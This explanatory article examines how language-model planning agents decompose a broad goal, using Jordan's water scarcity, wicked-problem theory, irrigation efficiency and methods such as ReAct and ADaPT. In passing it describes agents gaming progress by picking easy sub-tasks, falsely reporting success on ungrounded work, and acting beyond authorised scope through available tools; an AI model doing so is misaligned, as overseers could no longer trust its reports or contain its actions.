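# AI planning agents and broad goals such as water scarcity: splitting the problem, reliability and risk

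## What it means to give an AI agent a goal such as water scarcity

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing again. A person can give an agent a small job, such as repairing a known fault in a program, or a broad goal, which is an aim with no fixed method, end point or test of success. To work on a broad goal such as "Reduce water scarcity in Jordan", an agent has to decide what scarcity means, find out how much water there is and who uses it, and split the work into sub-tasks in a sensible order. The agent may also carry out some of those sub-tasks itself if its operators allow it.

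*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work over long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state and a criterion for completion that someone can check. By that definition, reducing water scarcity is not yet a task. Someone must first turn it into tasks, and a planning agent does much of that work instead of the person who typed the goal.

### One turn of the loop

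A language model takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. On its own it cannot open a file, send a message or recall last week's conversation. Those abilities come from the harness, the software around the model. Through the harness, the model can call functions known as tools, such as a web search, a calculator or an email account. According to Chen and colleagues, a harness contains the control loop, a closed environment where tools run, a layer that reads and writes memory, the logic for retries and recovery, and any coordination of other agents that do part of the work.

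Suppose an agent is trying to find out how fast Jordan is using up its groundwater. At the start of a turn, the harness combines the goal, a description of each tool, the latest results and any earlier notes into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model replies with some reasoning and a request in a fixed format, in this case to download a planning document from the water ministry's website. The harness checks that the download tool is on the permitted list and runs it. If the site does not respond, the harness tries again or passes the error message to the model. If the download works, the harness adds the document to the text and the next turn starts.

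The model now has a passage from *The Ministry of Water and Irrigation's Strategic Plan for the Years 2025-2027*, which puts Jordan's groundwater extraction in 2023 at about 683 million cubic metres, against a safe limit of about 418 million. It can request a calculation of the excess (265 million cubic metres, or 63% of the limit), save the answer in a notes file and then look for the cause. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a request, or when the harness stops it because the time or money has run out.

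The notes file matters because a model can use only the text that fits into its context window, the amount it can take in at once, and a long task produces far more than that. The harness therefore shortens older material or moves it into files that the agent can search. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the size of the window with memory, because an agent can have a very large window and still begin every session with nothing from earlier ones. A water plan runs for years, so an agent that helped to carry one out would depend heavily on its notes.

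### Advising, preparing and acting

Using AI on water scarcity can mean quite different jobs. An agent can advise by writing a document, such as a memo that compares desalination with leak repair. It can do preparatory work, such as collecting data, building a model of a river basin or drafting a tender that an official will check and send. Or it can act directly, by sending an email, placing an order or closing a valve.

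Much of the AI now used for fresh water does preparatory work, and most of it does not involve language-model agents. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Securing freshwater for all* describes neural networks that correct rainfall records, map lakes and reservoirs from satellite images, and help forecast floods and droughts. Language models play a smaller part in its account, for example as moderators in planning meetings.

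*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single system for Jordan that would take on roughly these jobs in stages. It would connect a language-model agent to a water utility's sensors and hydraulic models. At first the agent would only alert operators. Later it would recommend responses for them to approve, and eventually it would control valves and pumps itself under human oversight. So far the team has built the monitoring and reporting. They tested it by simulating a leak of 30.1 litres a second in a model of an Amman district with 1,164 junctions. An ordinary Python script flagged 15 pipes with unusual flow around the leak, and a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turned the findings into a report that recommended isolating the zone immediately. The system did not operate any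 valves, and many Jordanian networks still have valves that must be turned by hand. The test is evidence that a small model can write up a fault report, but it does not show whether an agent could safely run a network.

The three jobs carry different risks because they give people different chances to catch a mistake before it does harm. Bad advice does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it. Bad preparation is harder to catch, since a wrong unit in a dataset can pass into a model and then into a budget, and the people who approve the budget may never look at the dataset. When an agent acts, its action can take effect before anyone has checked it. Zawya's *Jordan overhauls water sector amid deepening MENA water crisis* reports that many households in Amman have running water for only 12 to 24 hours a week. If an agent mistook a faulty sensor for a burst main and shut a valve during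 those hours, a neighbourhood could lose its supply for the week.

Which of these jobs an agent does depends on its authorised scope and on whether the harness enforces it, rather than on the wording of the goal. Authorised scope means the systems, money and actions the agent has permission to use. Given the same sentence about water scarcity, an agent with a search tool writes a memo, while one with a company account may make purchases. An agent set up to give advice can still act if its harness includes a working email tool.

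### What counts as water scarcity

Hydrologists and development agencies distinguish physical from economic water scarcity. A place has physical scarcity when its rivers, lakes and aquifers cannot meet demand, including the needs of ecosystems. It has economic scarcity when there is enough water but people lack the money, pipes, pumps or institutions to get it. A desalination plant may help with physical scarcity, while economic scarcity calls for wells, finance and a working utility. A plan that mistakes one for the other can cost a great deal and do little to relieve the shortage.

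The best-known thresholds date back to work by the Swedish hydrologist Malin Falkenmark in the 1980s and are based on renewable water per person per year. Below 1,700 cubic metres (1.7 million litres) a country is under water stress, below 1,000 it has water scarcity, and below 500 the scarcity is absolute. *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025), written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), defines renewable water as the long-term average yearly flow of rivers and recharge of aquifers from rainfall. It puts the world average for 2022 at 5,326 cubic metres per person and Northern Africa's at 565. The thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't account for how much water people use, whether it is clean or whether it reaches them.

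The UN's own measure belongs to the Sustainable Development Goals, where it has the number 6.4.2. It compares use with supply. UN-Water's *Progress on the level of water stress* (2024) gives the formula:

Water stress (%) = TFWW / (TRWR − EFR) × 100

TFWW is the total fresh water that all major sectors withdraw in a year, TRWR is the total renewable freshwater resources, and EFR is the environmental flow requirement, the water that must stay in rivers and wetlands to sustain their ecosystems. Statistics Korea classifies values below 25% as no stress, 25 to 50% as low, 50 to 75% as medium, 75 to 100% as high, and above 100% as critical. The formula counts withdrawal (water taken from a source) rather than consumption (the part that does not return to it). A country can therefore exceed 100% by pumping down its aquifers or by withdrawing the same water again after it has flowed back.

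The least certain term is the environmental flow. The UN metadata for the indicator describe the methods of estimating it as "extremely variable" and leave water quality out of the calculation. For example, a country might have 10 billion cubic metres of renewable water and withdraw 3.6 billion. If its ecosystems need 4 billion, the stress is 60%, which is medium. If its officials estimate that need at 2 billion, the same withdrawals give a stress of 45%, which is low.

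Countries can also rank differently on water per person and on water stress. In the figures of Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, Jordan has the world's eighth-lowest renewable water per person, behind Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Yemen, the Maldives, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. In a somewhat older fact sheet from Waternet, Jordan is fifth in the water stress ranking by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. Only four countries rank as more stressed, so at least three of the seven with less water per person must either rank as less stressed than Jordan or be missing from that list. The two rankings are a few years apart, but renewable water is a long-term average and changes slowly.

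A water stress figure can be low even where people do not have enough water. If they withdraw little because they have no pumps or pipes, this economic scarcity keeps the figure down. Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno report that sub-Saharan Africa withdraws 89.5 cubic metres per person a year, against a world average of 480.

Estimates of how many people are affected differ even more. FAO's *Indicator 6.4.2* states that 9% of the world's population, roughly 750 million people, live in water-stressed countries. Stockholm Resilience Centre cites an estimate that four billion people face severe scarcity in at least one month of the year. The first figure classifies whole countries, while the second also includes people whose shortage is seasonal. National figures also hide dry river basins, and the full report on the indicator by FAO and UN-Water (2024) includes cases from Italy, Brazil and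 Rwanda that calculate it basin by basin. An agent that has to reduce scarcity will target different places, and perhaps different people, depending on which number it adopts.

### Jordan

Jordan has about 11 million people and very little water by any of these measures. Jordan's Ministry of Water and Irrigation, in its *National Water Strategy 2023-2040* (2023), put renewable fresh water at 61 cubic metres per person in 2021 and projected 35 by 2040, when the population may reach 16.8 million. The ministry's plan for 2025–2027 repeats the 2021 figure. Zawya quotes a World Bank figure of 84, and Fasha and colleagues use 90. Some of the gap may come from method, because a run of dry years lowers a current estimate but not a long-term average. All three numbers are far below 500, so Jordan's class stays the same. The choice would matter for an agent that has to report progress, because switching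 from the ministry's baseline to the World Bank's would show a 38% improvement with no new water.

Jordan used 1,093 million cubic metres of water in 2021. The ministry attributes 48.6% of this to irrigation, 47.5% to towns and households, and 3.3% to industry. Foresight4Food's *Understanding Water Conversion To Food In Jordan's Food System* (2025) reports that agriculture used 537 million cubic metres in 2022. Industry earns the most per cubic metre and farming the least, especially in the highlands, so a plan based only on money would take water away from farms. But the ministry also treats food security as a national priority in its strategy, and acknowledges there that this sometimes conflicts with the economic aim. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the term "wicked problems" for social problems like this, which have no agreed statement and no final test of a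 solution.

Non-revenue water is water that a utility supplies but does not bill for, because of leaks, theft or faulty metering. The strategy aimed to cut its share from around 50% to 35% when a new desalination scheme opens, and to 25% by 2040. The news site Khaberni reports in *وزير المياه* ("The water minister") that the minister, Raed Abu Al-Saud, told parliament during the debate on his 2027 budget that the share had fallen from 52% to 40.7% in three years. He put each percentage point at about 5 million cubic metres, so the whole reduction comes to about 56 million a year. Not all of that is extra water, since installing a new meter or billing a formerly illegal connection lowers the share without saving anything. The reduction also may not last. Amman cut its losses from 46% to 34% between 2005 and 2010, but Fasha and colleagues write that such gains typically disappear without sustained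 management.

The largest new source in the strategy is the National Water Carrier, which is to desalinate 300 million cubic metres of seawater a year at Aqaba on the Red Sea and pump it north to Amman through a 450-kilometre pipeline system. The ministry's plan for 2025–2027 gave 2028 as the start date, but Zawya now gives 2030. Shared among 11 million people, the new water would come to about 27 cubic metres each per year, so the rest of the rise from 60 to 110 cubic metres per person that the same Zawya article attributes to the project would have to come from other sources. The ministry expects the gap between municipal supply and demand to widen again from 2035, even with the carrier running.

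Jordan's water strategy is a government's response to a goal that a user could give an agent in one line. It runs to 2040, and besides pipes and desalination it covers new laws, tariffs, an independent regulator and agreements with the neighbouring countries where about a quarter of Jordan's renewable water originates. Whether an agent could do anything comparable depends first on whether such a problem can be split into parts that someone can work on separately and check. If it can, the agent still has to carry the plan through hundreds or thousands of steps without losing track of it. It also matters what the agent does when the goal seems to require money, access or control that nobody has given it.

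## Can a problem like water scarcity be split into parts?

Decomposition means splitting a goal into sub-tasks and working out their order and dependencies. It relies on the assumptions that the goal can be stated, that its parts affect one another only weakly, and that finishing the parts achieves the whole. These assumptions hold for many engineering jobs, but each is questionable for water scarcity.

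*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a parable to show why people split large jobs. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to put down their work whenever the phone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces each time, so he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses the work on only a few parts when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch in about four of every 100,000 attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000), while Hora finishes a unit of ten in about nine of every ten. Simon's rough estimate is that Tempus takes 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though an exact count of the expected steps gives a figure nearer 2,000.

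A person or an agent working on a water plan for months will also face interruptions and mistakes, and finishing sub-tasks along the way protects the earlier work. But Hora's method depends on his units staying together when he puts them down and on ten good units always making a good larger one, and neither is guaranteed in a water project.

### Stating the goal

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasted social policy with chess and mathematics, where the problem is clear and people can tell when they have solved it. They listed ten properties that distinguish wicked problems, and several of them describe water scarcity well.

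A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind. A planner who thinks Jordan's shortage comes from leaking pipes needs pressure readings and repair records, while one who blames farming in the highlands needs crop prices and well licences. Rittel and Webber argued that no experiment can settle which explanation is right, since planners can always defend the one they prefer. If the utility repairs the leaks and the taps still run dry, a planner who blamed the leaks can reply that the shortage would otherwise have been worse, or that the repairs need more time to take effect.

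An agent given the goal "Reduce water scarcity in Jordan" might start by proposing sub-tasks on new supply, leaks and tariffs. This list reflects a view of what causes the shortage, even though it looks neutral, and a different list would send money to different people. Rittel and Webber made a similar point about optimisation models, which need a set of allowed solutions, a set of constraints and a measure of performance. They thought that choosing these inputs was the wicked part of the problem and probably mattered more than the search that follows.

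Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that the result is good enough. An agent with such a goal would stop for much the same reasons. There is also no final test of a solution, because a large project has consequences for decades and the later ones may outweigh the benefits. Trial and error helps little when each trial is so expensive. Rittel and Webber give the example of a freeway, which nobody can build just to see how it works, and the same is true of the National Water Carrier.

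Other scholars think this account is too absolute. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, object that writers on the subject "totalise", treating every hard problem as one intractable mass. They argue that some problems are more wicked than others, and that efforts to address them should be judged by progress, since nobody can expect a full solution. ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a summary of their paper by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, describes a grid of nine types of problem. One axis is what decision-makers know: both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The other axis is how divided the people involved are. They may share knowledge and interests, have scattered knowledge but broadly agree, or differ in both.

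Different parts of Jordan's shortage would fall in different cells of this grid. A burst main is close to the tame corner, because the utility knows the fault and the remedy and hardly anyone gains from the leak. Illegal connections are harder, since some people would lose water they now get for free. Moving water from highland farms to towns is harder still, because farmers, city households and officials who worry about food supplies want different things. Splitting the problem helps because crews can repair pipes while the dispute over farming continues. A risk is that an agent that measures its progress by the number of finished sub-tasks would have a reason to keep choosing the tame ones.

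Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept of wicked problems altogether. They describe what others call wickedness as political distance between the people asking about a problem. Practitioners deal with this distance by opening some sub-questions and closing others until they have partial answers they can act on. In their conference paper *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull separate uncertainty about facts from disagreement over values. In their terms, a problem is fully structured when people are sure of the facts and agree on the values, and it stays structured only as long as a dominant group keeps it that way. On this view, people negotiate how to split a problem, and a drought or a change of government can undo the split. The paper also warns that powerful groups sometimes present a problem as settled when it is not. An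 agent's tidy list of sub-tasks could help them do so, even if nobody intended it.

In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos point out that the ten properties are vague enough to cover every social problem on a broad reading and almost none on a narrow one. They also think Rittel and Webber were too pessimistic about social science, and give as a counter-example the work of Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who received the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty. This second objection is a good one for measures that a government can try in some villages and not in others, such as new meters or a subsidy for farm equipment, but it is much weaker for a desalination scheme that a country will build once.

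The goal can therefore be clear enough to work on if someone entitled to make the choice has made it. "Cut Jordan's groundwater extraction to the safe limit by 2040" has an end state and a date, but it doesn't specify who must pump less or how many hours a week the taps run in Amman. An agent could draft ten such goals and estimate who would gain or lose under each, but it has no more right than an engineer to choose one. Rittel and Webber wrote that replacing political groups' judgement with experts' judgement may make the reasons clearer without improving the outcome, and the same objection applies to an agent's judgement.

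### How strongly the parts interact

Even when the goal is agreed, work on one part of the problem may still disturb another. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, not on the details of what happens inside them.

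His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles hold the same amount of air, the temperature T of cubicle i changes according to

Rate of change of Tᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is zero if they have no common wall, large if they are in the same room, and smaller than some low limit ε if a room wall separates them. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, although the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once each room has evened out, a single thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

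Some parts of a water system behave like these rooms. Two river basins on either side of a mountain ridge may exchange very little surface water. A utility can also repair a pipe in Amman without considering the aquifer below, because the repair takes hours and the aquifer changes over years. But a plan that runs to 2040 has to account for overpumping. In 2023 Jordan pumped about 0.7 million cubic metres a day more than the safe limit. Over seventeen years, that excess would come to 4.5 billion cubic metres, or 15 years of full output from the planned National Water Carrier.

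The description fits badly within a single basin. Water that an upstream farm consumes is no longer there for users downstream, so they are very strongly linked. Wells in the same aquifer also affect one another, since each lowers the water level for the rest. Simon found a comparable exception in the economy. Most industries depend heavily on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so an economist has to treat it separately. A water plan has to treat a shared river or aquifer separately for the same reason. It also has to do this for the electricity supply and the public budget, which desalination plants, pumping stations and pipe repairs all draw on.

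Parts of a problem that are far apart aren't necessarily separate. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions between distant things, and so does a pipeline. Once the National Water Carrier opens, a power failure near Aqaba, on the Red Sea coast, could reduce the supply in Amman. A plan that treats the two cities as separate sub-tasks may therefore stop being correct when the pipeline opens.

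Policy problems can be linked even when no water flows between them. Hoppe and Turnbull use the systems theorist Russell Ackoff's word "mess" for a set of problems that nobody can separate. Their example is the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which divide sustainable development into separate aims that still affect each other. For instance, an irrigation scheme can serve the goal on hunger while raising the water stress figure under the goal on water.

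How far a planner can split up a problem like water scarcity depends on the time period. Crews in two districts can work independently for a month, but over ten years the districts compete for the same aquifer and budget. If an agent split the goal only once, at the start, its description of the problem would become less accurate as the work went on.

### When finished parts do not add up

Farming accounts for nearly half of Jordan's water use, so a plan to reduce scarcity would probably include a sub-task to make irrigation more efficient. Irrigation efficiency is the share of the water applied to a field that is used productively there, mostly by passing through the crop. The obvious way to raise it is to replace flooded furrows with drip irrigation, which delivers water close to the roots through small tubes. *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, *Science*,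 2018) explains why this often leaves no more water for anyone else.

If a farm withdraws 100 units of water and its crops consume 60, the other 40 drain back to the river or aquifer, where other people use them. Suppose drip irrigation raises the consumed share to 90%. If the farmer still withdraws 100 units and uses the improvement to irrigate more land, consumption rises to 90 units and only 10 return. The farm has become more efficient, but the other users in the basin have 30 fewer units between them.

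Now suppose the farmer keeps the same crop on the same land but withdraws only 67 units. The crop still consumes 60, and about 7 return to the basin. The basin's net loss is 60 units, the same as when the farmer withdrew 100 and 40 returned, so it has gained nothing. To leave 10 extra units for others, the farmer would have to withdraw about 56 and grow a sixth less.

This version of the example leaves out evaporation from wet soil. Grafton and colleagues give typical shares that include it. Under surface irrigation, the crop uses 50% of the water, 20% evaporates and 30% returns. For drip irrigation, the shares are 90%, 5% and 5%. The table applies these shares to a farm that starts by withdrawing 100 units, with consumption defined as crop use plus evaporation.

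| Irrigation | Withdrawn | Crop use | Evaporation | Return flow | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Drip, same withdrawal, more crops | 100 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Drip, same crops | 55.6 | 50 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 52.8 |

With the same crops, drip now saves the basin about 17 units, because less water evaporates. This saving is much smaller than the 44-unit fall in withdrawals, and it is uncertain. The article gives wide ranges for the shares of water that go into the crop or evaporate, which its authors describe as their own judgement. If surface irrigation puts 70% into the crop and loses 10% to evaporation, while drip puts 85% into the crop and loses 15%, switching to drip with the same crops raises consumption slightly, from 80 units to 82.

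The amount of water saved also depends on where the return flow used to go. If it drained into the sea or a salty aquifer, nobody could reuse it, so the whole fall in withdrawals is a saving. The same drip system can therefore be a good investment near the coast and a poor one upstream of a town.

In practice, farmers often expand irrigation. In Rajasthan, India, subsidies for drip irrigation raised farm incomes but also increased the irrigated area and the total amount of water applied. In the Souss and Tensift basins of Morocco, farmers planted trees more densely, irrigated more land and switched to crops that need more water, while less water drained back to aquifers that were already overused. In Idaho, more efficient irrigation along the Snake River reduced the recharge of the local aquifer, which has declined by about 30% since the mid-1970s even though precipitation increased. Grafton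 and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the paradox, so they show the same mechanism under very different climates and governments but not how often the paradox occurs.

An agent could complete the irrigation sub-task perfectly and still leave the basin worse off. The error would be hard to see in the UN's water stress figure, which counts withdrawals. In the first example, the farm that keeps its crop withdraws a third less water, so its contribution to the figure falls by a third, even though no one gains any water.

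Grafton and colleagues recommend water accounts that record every inflow, use and return flow, from the single farm to the whole basin. They also call for a cap on how much water farmers extract or how much land they irrigate. The level of the cap matters, because a limit of 100 units in the example would still allow consumption to rise from 60 to 90. The accounts and the cap belong to no single farm, so a plan with only farm-level sub-tasks would leave both out.

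### Where a divided programme worked

Singapore shows that a government can split a water problem into parts and combine the solutions. The city-state has little land to store rain, and for decades it has depended on water from Malaysia under an agreement that ends in 2061. Its water agency, PUB, built up a supply from four sources: rain from local catchments, imports from Malaysia, treated wastewater known as NEWater, and desalinated seawater. Engineers could design and expand a treatment or desalination plant as a separate project, and a shortfall in one source did not have to stop the others.

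Several features of Singapore made this easier. PUB manages drainage and sewerage as well as the water supply, so one organisation sees both the water supplied to customers and the water that comes back. Very little irrigated farming competes with households and industry for water. The goal was also fairly clear, since the treaty has an end date and officials could measure how much each source delivered.

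Geography helped too, because a coastal city's wastewater would otherwise flow into the sea, where no one could use it. Recycling it therefore really saves water, as drip irrigation does when the return flow would have gone to waste. Farms or towns downstream of an inland city such as Amman may depend on its wastewater, and recycling it for households could take it away from them.

Even Singapore's sources are not fully independent, because recycling needs water from the other three. If a city recycles 40% of the water it uses, every 100 litres of new water can support about 167 litres of use (100 divided by 0.6). A drought that cuts new water by 10 litres therefore cuts use by almost 17 litres. PUB can plan for this because it controls the whole cycle. If a separate agency ran each source, the agencies could easily count the same water twice.

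### Small steps instead of a full plan

The political scientist Charles Lindblom offered an alternative to comprehensive planning in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. In the textbook method, officials rank their values, list every possible policy and compare all the consequences. Lindblom thought this impossible for complicated problems. He observed that officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one that enough people agree on, and adjust the policy after seeing the result. People can support the same policy without agreeing on the final goal. For example, a farmers' union that wants to prove its members use little water could support meters on wells, as could an environmental group that wants evidence of overuse.

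Small steps avoid some of the difficulties with decomposition. Officials can begin before anyone has fully stated the goal, and mistakes do less harm because each change is limited. ANZSOG describes incremental adjustment as learning by doing at a manageable scale, in contrast to attempts to transform a whole policy at once. An agent could, for example, propose drip irrigation in one valley, measure the return flow for two seasons and revise the proposal before anyone extends it to other valleys.

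Rittel and Webber objected to this approach. Solving a problem at too low a level can make the larger problem harder to solve, because people and organisations adapt to the small improvement. Their example is an office that computerises its procedures. The work becomes cheaper and easier, but the organisation becomes harder to restructure because change is more expensive and the people who control the information have gained power.

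The Moroccan farms suggest how this could happen with water. A subsidy for drip tubes is a small step that an official can cancel the following year. But if farmers have used the tubes to plant orchards, the trees will still be there after the subsidy ends, and their owners will fight any later cut in water. Small steps are revisable only if people do not make lasting investments that depend on them. Some measures, such as a pipeline, cannot be taken in small steps because they deliver no water until they are finished.

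### Conditions for a sound split

Whether a ministry or an agent splits the problem, someone with authority must choose the measure of success, the target date and the people who may have to give something up. The sub-tasks also need a single account of the water, money and electricity they share, with a limit on how much each sub-task may take. Each sub-task will have an acceptance test to decide whether it is done, but someone must also measure the whole basin, because every sub-task can pass its test while the river shrinks. Planners should review the split before the sub-tasks' small effects on one another add up. They should also delay irreversible steps until they have learned more about the problem from cheaper ones.

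Repairing leaks in Jordan comes close to meeting these conditions. The utility can work district by district, compare the flow before and after, and correct a bad repair. The repairs still need the shared account, because some leaked water may seep into an aquifer that other people pump from, in which case the basin saves less water than the utility does. Drip irrigation does not meet the conditions on its own, and would need a cap on consumption and a record of return flows.

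The National Water Carrier is only partly separable from the rest of the problem. It would bring in water from outside the basins, so its output would add to the supply whatever the farms did, but it would also take a large share of the money and electricity in the account and would be expensive to reverse. An agent could fairly easily divide its construction into pumping stations, pipe sections and contracts, but the decision to build it can't be divided that way because it depends on how much Jordanians are willing to pay for water and what they would give up to have it.

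## How language-model agents break a goal into sub-tasks

An agent can split a goal into sub-tasks before it starts work, choose one step at a time as results come in, or split a task only after an attempt at it has failed. The choice affects which sub-tasks the agent finds, how easily it can change the plan, and whether anything outside the language model checks the plan.

### Earlier planners

Means-ends analysis dates from the late 1950s, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw used it in their General Problem Solver program. The program compared the current state with the goal and picked an action that would reduce the difference. If the action was not yet possible, meeting its missing preconditions became the next goal. For a water shortage in Amman, such a program might pick building a desalination plant, find that the plant needs a loan, and make getting the loan its next goal.

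From the 1970s, researchers developed hierarchical task networks, in which engineers write recipes for splitting each kind of task. A recipe for mending a water main might list closing the valves, digging, replacing the pipe and testing it. The planner chooses recipes and puts their steps in order, but it can't split a task that has no recipe.

Both methods need someone to translate the problem into a form a program can use. In Newell's definition, a problem consists of initial states, goal states and constraints on the path between them. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, had a language model do this translation for variants of a puzzle about measuring out water with two unmarked jugs. The puzzle's goal state is given. For Jordan, an agent can look up the initial state and many of the constraints, such as budgets and treaties, but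 someone still has to choose the goal states.

In spring 2023 the programmers Toran Bruce Richards and Yohei Nakajima released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, respectively, which applied language models to goals of any kind. BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the top item, another added new items based on the result, and a third reordered the list. The program needed no recipes, but nothing outside the model checked whether an item was sensible or complete.

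### Planning first

The simplest method used today separates planning from execution:

```
plan = model("List the sub-tasks and what each one needs", goal)
for task in plan, in order of dependency:
    results[task] = run(task)
return model("Combine the results", results)
```

The tree below shows how this method could break down the goal "Reduce water scarcity in Jordan by 2035". Its three levels are the goal, five branches and eleven sub-tasks. The right-hand column lists what each sub-task needs before it can start.

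```
Reduce water scarcity in Jordan by 2035
|
|-- A. Decide what to measure
|     A1. Choose measure, baseline and target     a person's decision
|     A2. Build a water account for each basin    A1
|
|-- B. Bring in more water
|     B1. Check the National Water Carrier dates  nothing
|     B2. Find towns that could reuse wastewater  A2
|
|-- C. Lose less from the pipes
|     C1. Rank districts by water lost            A2
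|     C2. Repair the worst districts first        C1, E1
|
|-- D. Pump and consume less
|     D1. Put meters on farm wells                E1
|     D2. Cap consumption in each basin           A2, D1
|     D3. Subsidise drip irrigation               D2, E1
|
|-- E. Pay for it
      E1. Set one budget for money and power      B1
      E2. Propose new tariffs                     E1
```

Many dependencies cross from one branch to another, so the order of work differs from the order of the list. Only A1 and B1 can start immediately. The longest chain runs from B1 through E1, D1 and D2 to D3, which puts the drip subsidy last. An agent that ignored dependencies and began with the easiest task might start with the subsidy, since buying drip tubing is simpler than capping water use. Without a cap, the subsidy could raise water consumption, as Grafton and colleagues showed.

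Like Jordan's own strategy, the tree covers new supply, leaks and tariffs. It leaves out the laws, regulator and agreements with neighbouring countries that the strategy includes, because its branches follow the water from source to user and institutions are not on that route. Starting with a different question, such as "Who would have to agree?", would have included them.

Even a close match with the strategy would be weak evidence that an agent plans well, because the strategy is public and the model may have seen it in training or found it with a search. The plan's end date is a better test of whether the agent understood the problem. The ministry expects the gap between municipal supply and demand to start widening again in 2035, so an agent whose plan stops that year could report success just before the shortage returns.

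A plan written in advance also goes out of date. An agent that used the National Water Carrier's old opening date of 2028, since moved to 2030, would count on two years of water that will not arrive. Many harnesses therefore call the planner again after each sub-task or after a failure.

### Asking what counts as success

An agent could avoid some wasted work by asking the user what should be different in 2035 before it divides the goal into sub-tasks. If the user answers that homes in Amman should have more water, the agent would prioritize leak repair and the pipes that distribute the new desalinated water. The carrier's 300 million cubic metres a year would all go to homes, and groundwater pumping could continue at its current rate.

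If the user answers that Jordan should stop overpumping its aquifers, the same 300 million cubic metres of desalinated water could replace pumped water. Extraction would fall from 683 million to 383 million cubic metres, below the safe limit of 418 million, but households would get no extra water. The tree would need a new sub-task for closing wells as the desalinated water arrives, because otherwise people could keep pumping and use the desalinated water as well.

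If the user wants a lower figure on the UN's water stress indicator, drip irrigation becomes more attractive, even though it may save very little water in the basin. An agent could point this out and ask whether the user wants the lower figure or more water.

Any of these answers turns A1 from a sub-task into an input and gives the other branches a direction. Without an answer, the agent makes the choice itself, often without flagging it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 6.8% of the agent failures it classifies to going ahead despite an ambiguity. That share covers only cases that a reader of the logs would recognise as failures, so it could miss a well-written plan for the wrong aim.

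### One step at a time, or only after a failure

ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, has no separate planning stage. It is the basic agent loop, with a short piece of written reasoning before each action:

```
history = [goal]
repeat:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": return the answer
    history = history + thought + action + run(action)
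```

An agent that plans one step at a time produces a chain of steps instead of a tree of sub-tasks. If it begins by looking up Jordan's groundwater, it will find the overpumping, then the highland farms, then the rules on well licences. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and the agent can react at once to a surprising result. But it may never reach Amman's leaking pipes, because it has no list of sub-tasks that includes them.

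ADaPT, which Archiki Prasad and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines the two approaches. The agent tries a task as it stands and splits it only if the attempt fails:

```
solve(task, depth):
    if attempt(task) succeeds: return success
    if depth = limit: return failure
    parts = model("Split this task", task)
    return whether solve(part, depth + 1) succeeds for the parts needed
```

For Jordan, this could produce a lopsided tree:

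```
Reduce water scarcity in Jordan by 2035          failed, so split
|-- Write a leak-repair plan for Amman           done at first attempt
|-- Estimate pumping from farm wells             failed, so split
|     |-- Find the list of licensed wells        done
|     |-- Map irrigated fields from satellites   done
|     |-- Estimate pumping from crops and area   done
|-- Draft a new tariff                           done at first attempt
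```

The plan-first tree splits the pipe task into two ordered sub-tasks. ADaPT keeps it as one, because the model wrote a repair plan without difficulty, and concentrates on the wells, where missing meter readings stopped the first attempt. This saves work when the easy parts are in fact easy. The weak point is that ADaPT relies on the model's own report of whether it succeeded, and the model could report success on a repair plan based on no district data.

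### Evidence that sub-goals help

A sub-goal is an intermediate state on the way to the goal, such as having the right page open. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested sub-goals on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, including shops, maps and a code repository. They first studied how agents failed. The most common failure was getting stuck midway, usually by repeating the same few actions, and its rate was roughly 42% to 49% across the models they examined.

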